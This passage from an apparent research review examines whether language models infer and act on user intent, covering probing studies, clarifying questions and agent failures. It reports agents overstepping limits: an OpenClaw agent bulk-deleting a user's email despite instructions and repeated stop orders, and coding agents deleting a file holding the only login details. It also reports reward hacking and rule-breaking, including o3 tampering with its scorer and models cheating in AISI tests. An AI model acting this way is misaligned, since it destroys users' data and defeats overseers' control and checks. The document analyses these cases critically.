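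Even the first three models used the sender's wish in their replies, though not consistently. People who asked for criticism got feedback 68 to 80% of the time, while people who wanted recognition got it 35 to 43% of the time.

Steering made the models less likely to offer feedback to anyone, and no better at using their representation of what the user wanted. When Kwon applied the same steering to messages that asked for blunt criticism, the two smaller Qwen models offered feedback in only 7% and 12% of replies. One can apply the idea of selectivity from the car-wash pairs here by subtracting the rate of unwanted feedback from the rate of requested feedback. With steering, this difference fell from about 0.4 to 0.1 or less for the two Qwen models. For Llama it stayed at about 0.25, since wanted and unwanted feedback declined together.

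The experimenter decided in advance which way to push, and so supplied the knowledge of what each sender wanted. The 98% result therefore shows that this direction can change replies, which meets the first of the two conditions. To show that a model relies on its own record of the sender's wish, an experimenter would have to erase that record and check whether the model then treated proud and self-critical senders alike. The experiments on grammatical number used this kind of test, but Kwon doesn't report one for intent.

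Kwon checked whether any push of the same size would have worked. In one test on 24 messages, pushing Qwen2.5-3B towards criticism produced feedback in 17 replies, and pushing it towards recognition produced feedback in 3, a difference of 14. None of 48 random directions matched this, but the best reached 13. For Qwen2.5-7B, the learned direction produced a difference of 16 and the best random direction 15. In another contrast, between people who want sympathy for a problem and people who want it solved, the probes did better than the word counter, but random directions changed the replies as much as the learned one did.

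Some of the disagreement may be about manners rather than understanding. A friend who admires a birdhouse and then suggests a coat of varnish hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything, and Kwon accepts that withholding feedback isn't always right. Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted raised simple acknowledgements to 93%, nearly as high as steering did. A vaguer instruction, to consider what the person was looking for, lowered them to 45%, apparently because it led the model to try to be more helpful by offering feedback.

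### Looking for the car in the activations

Li, Krishnan and Padman asked the same question about hidden constraints. They used 100 everyday scenarios like the car wash, each with one version where the constraint applied, one where it didn't, and one that stated it outright. They trained probes on the activations at the end of each prompt to tell the first version from the second. On scenarios not used in training, the probes were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. The paper's title states their conclusion that models know the constraint but don't use it.

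To test whether the model used its representation of the constraint, they copied activations from the last token of the prompt that stated the constraint into the model while it processed the prompt that left the constraint unstated. Researchers call this *patching*. They then measured how far the copied activations moved the model towards the right answer, in *nats*, the units of a natural logarithm.

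In Qwen3-14B, the average preference for the right answer rose by 6.38 nats, from 1.40 to 7.78. This means the right answer went from about 4 times as probable as the tempting one to about 2,400 times as probable. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same procedure changed the preference by -0.07 nats, effectively zero. Li, Krishnan and Padman infer that the constraint is present in the second model, but the part of the network that determines the answer doesn't use it.

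The probing result is weaker than it looks because it lacks a comparison with a classifier that only counts words. Two versions of a scenario must differ in some words, and a probe can separate them by any difference that recurs across scenarios. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was already right 87.5% of the time at layer 4, almost as often as at its best layer. In the birdhouse study, high accuracy so early was a sign that the probe could get the answer from the wording.

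The item set makes this worry more serious. Li, Krishnan and Padman drew the scenarios for their set, CORE100, from the earlier 500-prompt test. It is a different set from the later CORE-100, whose pairs human raters checked. Li and colleagues, a group that includes all three researchers, audited 100 pairs from the 500-prompt test and found that only 4 differed as little as CORE-100 requires. A probe trained on pairs like these might learn to recognise the style of the rewritten versions, so 94.5% and 88.0% are not good estimates of how often the models had inferred that a constraint applied.

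Patching avoids part of this problem because it measures an effect on the answer. But the copied activations came from a prompt that stated the constraint. The gain in Qwen3-14B shows that the model can use the constraint when given it, which agrees with the behavioural finding that stating the constraint helps. It doesn't show that the model had already inferred the constraint from the original prompt and failed to use it. The gain is also an average over all 100 scenarios, including the many that the model got right without patching, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers patching corrected.

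Copying the same activations into the versions without the constraint also had a puzzling effect. It moved Qwen3-14B only 0.84 nats away from the right answer. A useful repair should leave these cases alone, but if the activations carried the information that the car has to be there, and the model relied on it, they should have pushed the model further towards driving. Later layers may have corrected the answer using the rest of the prompt, or the activations may have carried something more specific to the scenario. Swapping in activations from a different scenario would help to distinguish these explanations. The paper mentions such a control but gives no results for it.

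The failure in GPT-OSS-20B is also hard to interpret. Li, Krishnan and Padman changed one layer at one token, and they acknowledge that a broader intervention might have worked. A model could get the constraint from an earlier part of the prompt without using what they changed.

They also report only weak correlations (0.13 and 0.22) between how strongly the probe detected the constraint and how strongly the model favoured the right answer. If the calculation covers both versions of each scenario, a low correlation is not a sign that the model ignored the constraint. Even a model that used the constraint perfectly would favour the right answer in both versions, although the constraint applies in only one.

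### Results that depend on the grader

The same paper also makes broader claims about behaviour, which have a separate problem because a single model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers. If the grading followed the protocol of the original 500-prompt test, the grader was told which constraint each scenario was about, the same information that led GPT-5.4 to mark correct answers as wrong. Qwen3-32B's error rate may be different, but the results look as if it made similar mistakes.

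Li, Krishnan and Padman report that Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was right in at most 4% of trials without the constraint, and their table includes an accuracy below zero, which is impossible. On the human-checked pairs, where a program read the model's choice directly, the model was right in 82% of trials without the constraint. The settings differed, but it is hard to believe that this explains the whole difference.

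This undermines the paper's findings that extended thinking and prompts asking for careful reasoning both make models apply constraints almost everywhere. Such prompts barely changed selectivity on the human-checked pairs. The probes and the patching experiment don't depend on the grader, because they use activations and answer probabilities. Better pairs would strengthen both, and Li and colleagues name probing and patching on pairs like the human-checked ones as a natural next step.

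### The user or the user's words

What users want often depends on who they are, so researchers have also looked for representations of the user inside models. In a talk, Viegas (2024) described a probe that could identify a user's social class from a chatbot's activations with 97% accuracy. If a user mentions owning a Rolls-Royce, the probe predicts that the user is wealthy. Viegas asked whether such a probe finds "a world model or a word model", meaning whether it detects a trait of the user or only a trait of the user's words.

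In at least one case, a model's activations seem to reflect the wording of its input more than what the user wants. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined the activations of a model that makes recommendations from written user profiles. The profiles fell into clear groups, but the groups matched the genres that 1,500 users had reviewed no better than random groups would. Romance readers were spread evenly across the groups, which followed the profiles' vocabulary. However, automatic grouping picks out the largest differences, so a probe trained to detect taste might still have found it.

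A probe's accuracy also depends on its training examples. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied 13 traits in three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Probes trained on messages that announced a trait scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages, where 1 is perfect, but 0.39 to 0.43 on ordinary conversations, where the model had to infer the trait from context. Probes trained on ordinary conversations scored about 0.7. The models evidently represent an announced trait differently from an inferred one. This is a reason for caution about the birdhouse messages, because Kwon built nearly all of them from templates. The probe did classify 23 freely written messages correctly, including one from somebody six months sober, but Kwon wrote those too.

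Holmov and colleagues define a user's trait as whatever the model answers when asked about the user, so their probes measure what the model would say about her, which may be wrong. When they changed one model's activations to represent the user as well-meaning, it refused 62% of the same harmful requests instead of 98%. Changing the represented gender of the user had much less effect, about the same as random changes.

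This is better evidence that the model uses intent than a probe could give, because the request stayed the same and only the model's representation of the user changed. But "intent" here means good or bad faith, which is much less specific than a purpose. The direction separating well-meaning from hostile users was also nearly the same as the one separating trusting from sceptical users, so the model may have represented only how friendly the user was in general.

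A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether it represents and uses the user's intent. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models notes that identified the user as one of 280 real or invented people. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 became 5 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would. It was also 7 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Yet the models' reasoning mentioned recognising the user in under 1% of trials. The study shows that a model can respond to something about a user without mentioning it, but it measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show what the models represented.

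### Acting on a wrong guess, and overruling a right one

A model can also reply poorly because it inferred something wrong about the user and acted on it. An early training version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or several other languages. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), using a tool that turns activations into a written description. One copy of the model writes the description, another tries to rebuild the activations from it, and training rewards accurate reconstruction.

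For one message, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. It seemed to have inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The cause was faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The model had learned to infer a user's native language because, in those examples, that language predicted the language of the reply.

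The descriptions often contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting only themes that recur and checking them in other ways. Here the changed word and the faulty examples served as the check.

Another test gives the clearest case of a model representing a request but not following it. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. Without hidden instructions, the model always gave one. When hidden instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was weighing odd answers against even ones. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted the difference back into activations, and added it while the model was reading the instructions. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than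 after a random change of the same kind.

This test is only an illustration, because small changes in the prompt affected the model's behaviour. But the model had both the user's request and a reason to ignore it, so misunderstanding the word "odd" is not a plausible explanation for the even numbers.

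## Requests that leave the purpose open: guessing and asking

Some messages don't contain enough information to show what the sender wants. If a user types "Book a table for Friday" and could mean either of two Fridays, reading the message more carefully won't settle which. An assistant can still notice that it doesn't know, and either guess or ask.

### How people settle what they mean

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker describes conversations in terms of *common ground*, the things that the participants accept for the purposes of the conversation and take each other to accept. On his account, to assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground, which works only if the hearers can tell what the speaker wants to add. Two friends who have been discussing this week's plans will both know which date "Friday" refers to. If nothing they share favours this Friday over next Friday, the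 hearer can understand every word and still not know which date the speaker means.

In 1991, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people build common ground, a process they called *grounding*. Speaker and hearer work together until both believe the hearer has understood well enough for their current purpose. Often a nod is enough, but someone taking down a telephone number will usually repeat it back, because one wrong digit makes the number useless.

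People in a conversation try to keep their joint effort low, and that effort depends on the medium. A listener across a table can look puzzled while the speaker is still talking, and the speaker will add "this Friday, I mean". In a text chat, the user finds out how the assistant understood her request only when the reply arrives, and a clarifying question requires another exchange.

### When a question is worth asking

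Suppose an assistant's best guess has a probability $p$ of being wrong, a wrong guess costs the user $L$, and answering a question costs her $q$ in time and trouble. Guessing then costs her $p \times L$ on average. If her answer is sure to settle the matter, asking costs only $q$, so the assistant should ask when

$$q < p \times L$$

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the user wants the table on the less likely of the two Fridays, and that a wrong date means a loss of 50 units while having to answer a question means a loss of 1. Booking the more likely Friday without asking then leads to an average loss of 15 units, so the assistant should ask. Asking would still be better if the chance of a mistake were only 3%, because the average loss from guessing would be 1.5 units.

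Suppose somebody asks for a biscuit recipe, and there is again a 0.3 chance that the assistant picks the wrong kind, because she may be American and mean something like a scone. If the recipe is wrong, she has to send a second message, which we can count as 2 units of inconvenience. Guessing therefore causes 0.6 units on average, less than asking a question would, so the assistant should give the likelier recipe.

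The assistant can also state its guess. If the restaurant allows free cancellation, it can book the likelier Friday and give the full date in its reply. A user who wanted the other Friday might lose only 3 units by changing the booking, which makes the average loss 0.9 units, slightly less than the loss from asking. This works only if the user notices the mistake. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents, and the failures they rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

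A question is worth less if the user may not know the answer, or if the model may not use it properly. If asking turns a wrong guess into a right reply only a fraction $u$ of the time, the condition becomes

$$q < u \times p \times L$$

If $u$ were only 0.05, even the question about the table wouldn't be worth asking. *Asking What Matters* (2026) similarly looks for the question in software work that the user can answer and whose answer would help the task most.

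The rule also needs a sensible estimate of $p$. A model that put the chance of the other Friday at 1% would calculate an average loss of 0.5 units and book without asking, because it had failed to detect the ambiguity. A model that put the chance at 30%, correctly estimated the loss from a wrong date and still booked without asking would have detected the ambiguity but guessed anyway. These two failures need different remedies, even though the user gets the same booking.

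### Noticing an ambiguity and answering anyway

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate the two failures with 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. They gave each question to ten models twice, once to judge whether it was ambiguous and once to answer it.

When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer questions, they nearly always did so directly, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that the models recognise the ambiguity but don't show this when answering.

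The evidence for "knowing" is weaker than these numbers suggest. Most of the models did worse on the clear questions, labelling many of them ambiguous, and a model that labelled every question ambiguous would have recognised all 575. The evidence for "not showing" is also flawed, because the models were instructed to answer in the second task. A clarifying question is also seldom worth asking about trivia. A good reply to the question about Annie would name all three actresses, which would count as a direct answer under Su and Cardie's categories. The models are also fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

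The result changes when the model has instructions to ask. *MIST* (2026) tested smart-home assistants that were supposed to ask about ambiguous commands. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 93.3% of the ambiguous requests, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 10.6% of the cases that called for a question. The larger model may be better at noticing ambiguity, or only better at following the instruction to ask about it. When the user named a device that didn't exist, every Gemini model failed to say so more than 70% of the time.

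### Chance and stakes

Under the rule, a good assistant will ask more often when it is less sure and when a mistake would do more harm. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied both conditions in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They took 69 routine software jobs, such as deleting an old branch (a separate line of work on the same code), and wrote 32 versions of each instruction without changing the job itself. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a system that other people relied on.

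The five agents tested asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer, but not nearly often enough. When the instruction named the target exactly, the agents did the right thing and nothing else in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When it used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one", they did so in 8.6% of such runs and changed something they shouldn't have in 75.1%.

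The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5 asked more than any other agent, but its rate of asking rose only from 42.0% to 47.1% with the higher stakes. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target raises an obvious question, such as which branch to use, whereas danger doesn't indicate which fact is missing. The agents' behavior is partly excusable because they were running in a mode that skips confirmation, so they may have had little reason to expect an answer, and because the stakes varied only in the wording of the instruction.

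### Requests that look complete

An ambiguous request contains wording that can be read in more than one way. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that missing information is harder to detect than ambiguity, because nothing in the request shows that it is missing.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared guessing with asking in *AM-Bench*. They wrote one complete version of each of 48 tasks and six versions in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that included a question with the same system's average result on the complete version.

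| State of the request | Success | Estimated success with questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent can hardly start without a goal, and when the goal was missing, the agents asked often enough that answers would have nearly tripled their success rate. They rarely asked when only a constraint was missing. If an answer would have raised a run's chance of success to the usual 76.5%, a gain of 3.2 points implies that they asked in only about 4% of runs. They finished the work as often as they did when the request was complete, but broke the unstated constraint every time they finished.

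The zero is a harsh score. Someone who knows what a car wash is can work out that the car has to be there, but an agent can't always be expected to guess a rule that nobody has told it, such as a ban on reading certain personal data. The low rate of asking is still a weakness, because an agent that never suspects a missing rule can't ask about it or look for it.

How often agents asked also varied by harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

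### Whether rewarding single replies teaches models to guess

Su and Cardie argue that models ask too few questions because of how they are trained. If raters prefer replies that look useful, they suggest, a model learns not to express uncertainty. They didn't test this, but it is plausible.

Suppose raters compare two replies to the request for a table. One books this Friday, and the other asks which Friday the user means. Each rater imagines being the user. The 70% who would have wanted this Friday prefer the booking because it saves them a message, and the other 30% prefer the question. Preference training therefore makes guessing more common, even though, by the rule above, its expected loss is 15 times that of asking. The worse reply wins because a rater who saves 1 unit counts as much as one who loses 50. The raters also never see what the assistant would have done with the answer.

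Early preference training also offered fewer chances to reward clarifying questions, because Ouyang's contractors skipped very unclear prompts, the kind most likely to need one.

In 2024, Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi tested the explanation more directly. They simulated how a conversation would continue after each reply, and preferred the replies that eventually led to the right answer. Models trained on these preferences were about 5% better at giving different users the answers they wanted than models trained on judgements of single replies. This small improvement supports the explanation.

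Single-reply training can't be the whole explanation, because how often a model asks can also depend on the software around it. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues conjecture that the Codex harness offers the model an explicit tool for asking. Models also differed greatly within OpenCode, where Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%.

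### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages, so a model may receive the missing details without having to ask. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models from early 2025 handled this badly. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and solving maths problems, and split each into small pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message. One problem became:

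1. How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?
2. He is preparing for a fight with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

A model that responds after the fourth message will probably answer three hours. The fifth message means that Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour, for a net gain of only 12, so he needs five hours. A model can easily correct itself here if it drops its first answer.

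In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the 15 models scored 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived in pieces than when they arrived complete. The models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces at once as a list, so rewording wasn't the cause. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, did no better than the others.

The models' consistency fell much more than their ability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's best runs with its worst. The best runs scored about 16% lower than before, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Always choosing the most probable token instead of sampling did little to reduce the gap.

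Laban and colleagues trace the problem mainly to answering too early. The models filled in missing details with assumptions, offered a full solution, and then relied too heavily on it when the user supplied the real details. A further test supports this explanation. After giving the request in pieces, the simulated user repeated all the pieces in one message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it had scored 90.9 when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. It had all the information in both cases, so something in the earlier conversation, which included its own wrong answers, must have lowered its score. A user in this position may do better to start a new conversation with everything in one message.

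The simulated users were artificial in that they never supplied two details together, gave up, or changed their minds. But when Laban and colleagues divided some of the instructions into only two pieces, the two models they tested still became much less reliable. A model with this weakness would also gain less from asking, because it might not make good use of the answer. According to the summary in *AgentAbstain* (2026), *ClarifyMT-Bench* found that ten models asked too few questions and that the problem worsened as conversations grew longer.

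### When the user doesn't know either

Asking doesn't help when the user doesn't know the relevant facts. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out. She asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the shop's records show that the first payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so the module would charge customers twice. She doesn't know this and would probably confirm that she wants the retry, so the agent has to read the records.

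Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that an agent could discover by reading files or running experiments. The first instruction never covered more than two of them. MiMo-v2.6-Pro, the best model at the first attempt, met all five in 28.1% of tasks, compared with 81.3% when the instruction stated them all. GPT-5.6-Sol met all five in 10.9%, compared with 64.1%. Meeting all five is a strict standard, but the share of individual requirements that GPT-5.6-Sol met was also lower, at 48.8% compared with 88.8%.

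The agents did infer some of what the owner needed. When Liu and colleagues told them to treat the instruction as a complete specification, the share of requirements met fell by 16 to 34 points for all eight leading models, compared with when they were free to investigate. In a review of 100 failures, the most common mistakes were replacing a rule the project documented with the agent's own (25%) and running a test that showed the problem but never fixing it (21%). In these cases the information was available to the agent, as it was to the models that missed the flaw in carrying water with a slotted spoon.

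Sometimes the user knows the missing detail but wouldn't think to mention it. In a scenario from *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's wireless earphones, one each. Connecting the earphones is quick, but with stereo sound each person hears only one channel, and the phone's balance is set well to the right. The agent should therefore switch to mono and centre the balance. It can find both settings if it looks for them.

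GPT-5.2-pro did best of 16 models, passing 48.3% of 205 such scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and another had passed, so the result doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. They also didn't let the agents ask questions. In the 156 partial failures they examined, one common pattern was acting without first checking the relevant settings or the calendar.

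Some of their requirements are debatable. They suggest that a person who turns on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may want an exception for emergency contacts. Many people would, but someone who wanted silence would be annoyed if the assistant let those calls through. An assistant that acts on unstated wishes is still guessing, and a wrong guess can be harder to spot than a literal reading.

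### What developers tell models, and users who want fewer questions

Developers give their models written guidance on when to guess and when to ask. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training Claude, Askell and Carlsmith write that helpfulness reflects care for people's "deep interests and intentions" and is not "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants her essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument changed. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The document generally relies on good judgement rather than strict rules, and it sets no threshold for how unclear a request must be before Claude asks.

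Under the first version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec (May 2024), an assistant talking to somebody in real time should ask if the task is markedly unclear, but it should normally not ask if its output goes straight to another program. This fits the rule, since a question is useless if nobody is there to answer it.

Assistants can also ask too much. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests for permission, and that the company introduced an automatic mode because people were tired of approving them. Asking for permission isn't quite the same as asking what someone means, but it has similar drawbacks. If the users were right every time, asking changed the outcome in only 7% of cases. If each question does 1 unit of harm by interrupting the user, asking is worthwhile only when a mistake would do more than about 14 units. Deleting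 a shared database would do far more harm than that, while listing the files in a folder would do none. Needless questions also make the necessary ones less effective, because people who are tired of being asked may approve things without reading them. Some of the 93% may therefore be mistakes that users let through.

A test made up only of vague requests can't detect needless questions, because a model that asked about everything would get full marks. *CLEAT* (2026) also included complete instructions. An agent trained to weigh the value of each question asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. Some other methods asked about vague instructions equally often but differed considerably in how well they could tell when a question was needed.

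## What the distinction predicts about reliability

When an AI agent empties a folder that the user only wanted tidied, somebody is likely to explain that the model "only completes text". That is true, but the model also completes text when it tidies the folder perfectly, so this doesn't explain why it failed. A useful explanation has to identify what went wrong between the user's message and the agent's action. There are four main possibilities:

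- The model never worked out the purpose of the message.
- It worked out the purpose, but this didn't affect what it did.
- The instruction disappeared from the text that the model was continuing.
- The model could tell what the user wanted but pursued something else, such as a high score.

The sceptic's claim that models follow familiar wording can explain why a model would miss the purpose of a request. It is much less useful for explaining failures in which an instruction disappears or a model knowingly breaks one.

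### The file called .env.old

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a casually worded request to tidy a folder of five files. Two files were junk and two belonged to the project. The fifth, ".env.old", held the only copy of the login details for a live database. Three of the four agents deleted it. In one version of the test, Claude Code deleted all five files, yet it would have passed a test that checked only whether the junk was gone.

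People often delete files with "old" in their names when they tidy up, so a model that went by the wording would delete this one. An agent that considered why people tidy folders might have looked inside the file first, or asked, so better intent resolution might have saved the login details. But a colleague in a hurry might have deleted a file with that name too. The agents may also have understood that the user wanted to lose only what she didn't need, and been wrong about whether she needed this file.

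Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios of this kind, each in two versions that differed only in whether they included a section stating the agent's permissions. In one comparison, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of scenarios without that section and in none with it. Claude Code could evidently respect a stated boundary, much as other models chose correctly once a prompt mentioned that the couch was too heavy to carry. Qu and colleagues consider the version with stated permissions a poor test, because the agent only has to compare its actions with a list. The same result gives users a good reason to write such a list, but they would have to foresee what the agent might do, and few people who want a folder tidied would think to mention passwords.

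Paired tests can reveal this weakness before an agent is given access to real files, provided they measure selectivity as well as caution. A second version of the folder, with the login details also stored safely elsewhere, would show whether the agent had spared the file for the right reason.

### An approved plan

Mittal and colleagues paraphrase one Reddit user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else," and classify it as *execution deviation*. The agent seems to have worked out what the user wanted and then not acted on it, since she had accepted the plan as a description of what she wanted. Kwon's small models did something similar when they represented a sender's wish for appreciation but offered feedback anyway.

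The complaint doesn't show what happened inside the agent. One step of the plan may have failed, leaving the agent to improvise, or the plan may have dropped out of the agent's context during a long job. The plan was already right, so a better understanding of the request wouldn't have improved it. That understanding might have helped later, if the agent had met an obstacle and needed to work out which parts of the plan mattered to the user and which it could change.

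Having the agent restate the goal before it acts can help, but a single restatement is not enough for a long job. Restating puts the goal in the text just before the model chooses an action, where it should have more influence. In the car-wash experiments, an instruction to set out the task first helped greatly by itself but did little inside a long commercial prompt. In the Reddit case, the plan already stated the goal, and the agent still departed from it. The agent, or a separate program, would have to compare each step with the plan and stop when they differ.

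### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her email to OpenClaw, an AI agent that ran on a computer in her home. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. In her real inbox, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting her messages.

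Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then told it to stop, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept running commands, including one with the note "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

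Yue's explanation was *compaction*. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces earlier parts with a shorter version. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and the shorter version left out her instruction to wait, so the model continued a text that no longer contained it.

If she is right, even a perfect reader of the remaining text couldn't have recovered her exact words, which counts against blaming the model's grasp of her intent. But that text presumably still showed that the agent was working through somebody's real email, and very few people want their email deleted in bulk before they have seen a list. A model that considered this would have checked with her first. Compaction also requires a judgement about intent. In many agents, a model writes the shorter version, and it should treat an order to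 wait for approval as more important than the subject line of a newsletter.

Compaction can't explain why her later messages had no effect. The software may have held them until the job finished, or the model may have received them and carried on, and the screenshot doesn't show which. Yue also wondered whether she had overlooked a setting that told the agent to be proactive, though she had deleted all the ones she could find.

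The agent later admitted violating her instructions and said it had saved a new rule to show her a plan and get approval before acting. The admission is weak evidence that it remembered the original instruction while it was deleting, because the conversation by then contained her protests, and a model could write an apology from those alone.

The simplest remedy for a lost instruction is for the software to store it separately and put it back after every compaction. For deletions, the software can also refuse to run the command until the user presses a button. This works even if nothing the user said remains in the model's context. Developers could also test an agent by giving it the same instruction with a small inbox and with an enormous one. Yue's weeks of trials used only a small inbox, so they could not have revealed the problem.

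### Cheating that a model can recognise

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to require. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a small program that ran as fast as possible. The scoring software calculated the right answer, then timed o3's program and compared the results. o3's program searched the scoring software for the answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a function that the timer depended on, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

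METR, which tests advanced models, then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

Better intent resolution might still have prevented the cheating, even though o3 could identify what the user wanted. Judging a plan when somebody asks about it is easier than raising the question unprompted, and o3 might not have considered the user's intention while it was writing the program. On some other tasks, it consistently maintained that its shortcuts were what the user intended. METR also allows that a model might treat such tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome.

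A second experiment makes ignorance a less plausible explanation. METR added instructions to another task, such as not to cheat or to solve the task in the intended way, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. Restating the goal therefore does little to prevent this kind of failure.

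o3's cheating is also hard to explain as imitation of human writing. METR had paid people to get the best score they could on its tasks, and it knew of only one who had cheated by attacking the scoring software, although people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. A model that wrote what programmers usually write would rarely attack that software. METR attributes the cheating to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high reward. How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set, where it could read all the scoring code.

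More recent tests give a less clear picture of what models know. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of tests in which models had to hack into a simulated system while keeping to certain rules. It reports that every model tried to break the rules in some runs. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and AISI accepts that some may have misunderstood the rules. But in some runs, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then went ahead. This is stronger evidence that a model knowingly disregarded the rules than o3's ten answers, because the model raised the problem before it acted. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6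 Sol considered whether it would be cheating and then went ahead, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own exceptions as acceptable.

By December 2026, cheating rates varied widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the lowest rate as 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. So an assistant built from a text predictor does not have to cheat often.

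These rates include cases other than knowing disregard. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent freeing up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. As with the deletion of ".env.old", the agent may not have realised that anybody needed the file. An evaluator could test this by telling the agent in half the runs that the other team was using it. If the agent then spared the file, it had only lacked that fact, but if it still deleted the file, ignorance would not explain the deletion.

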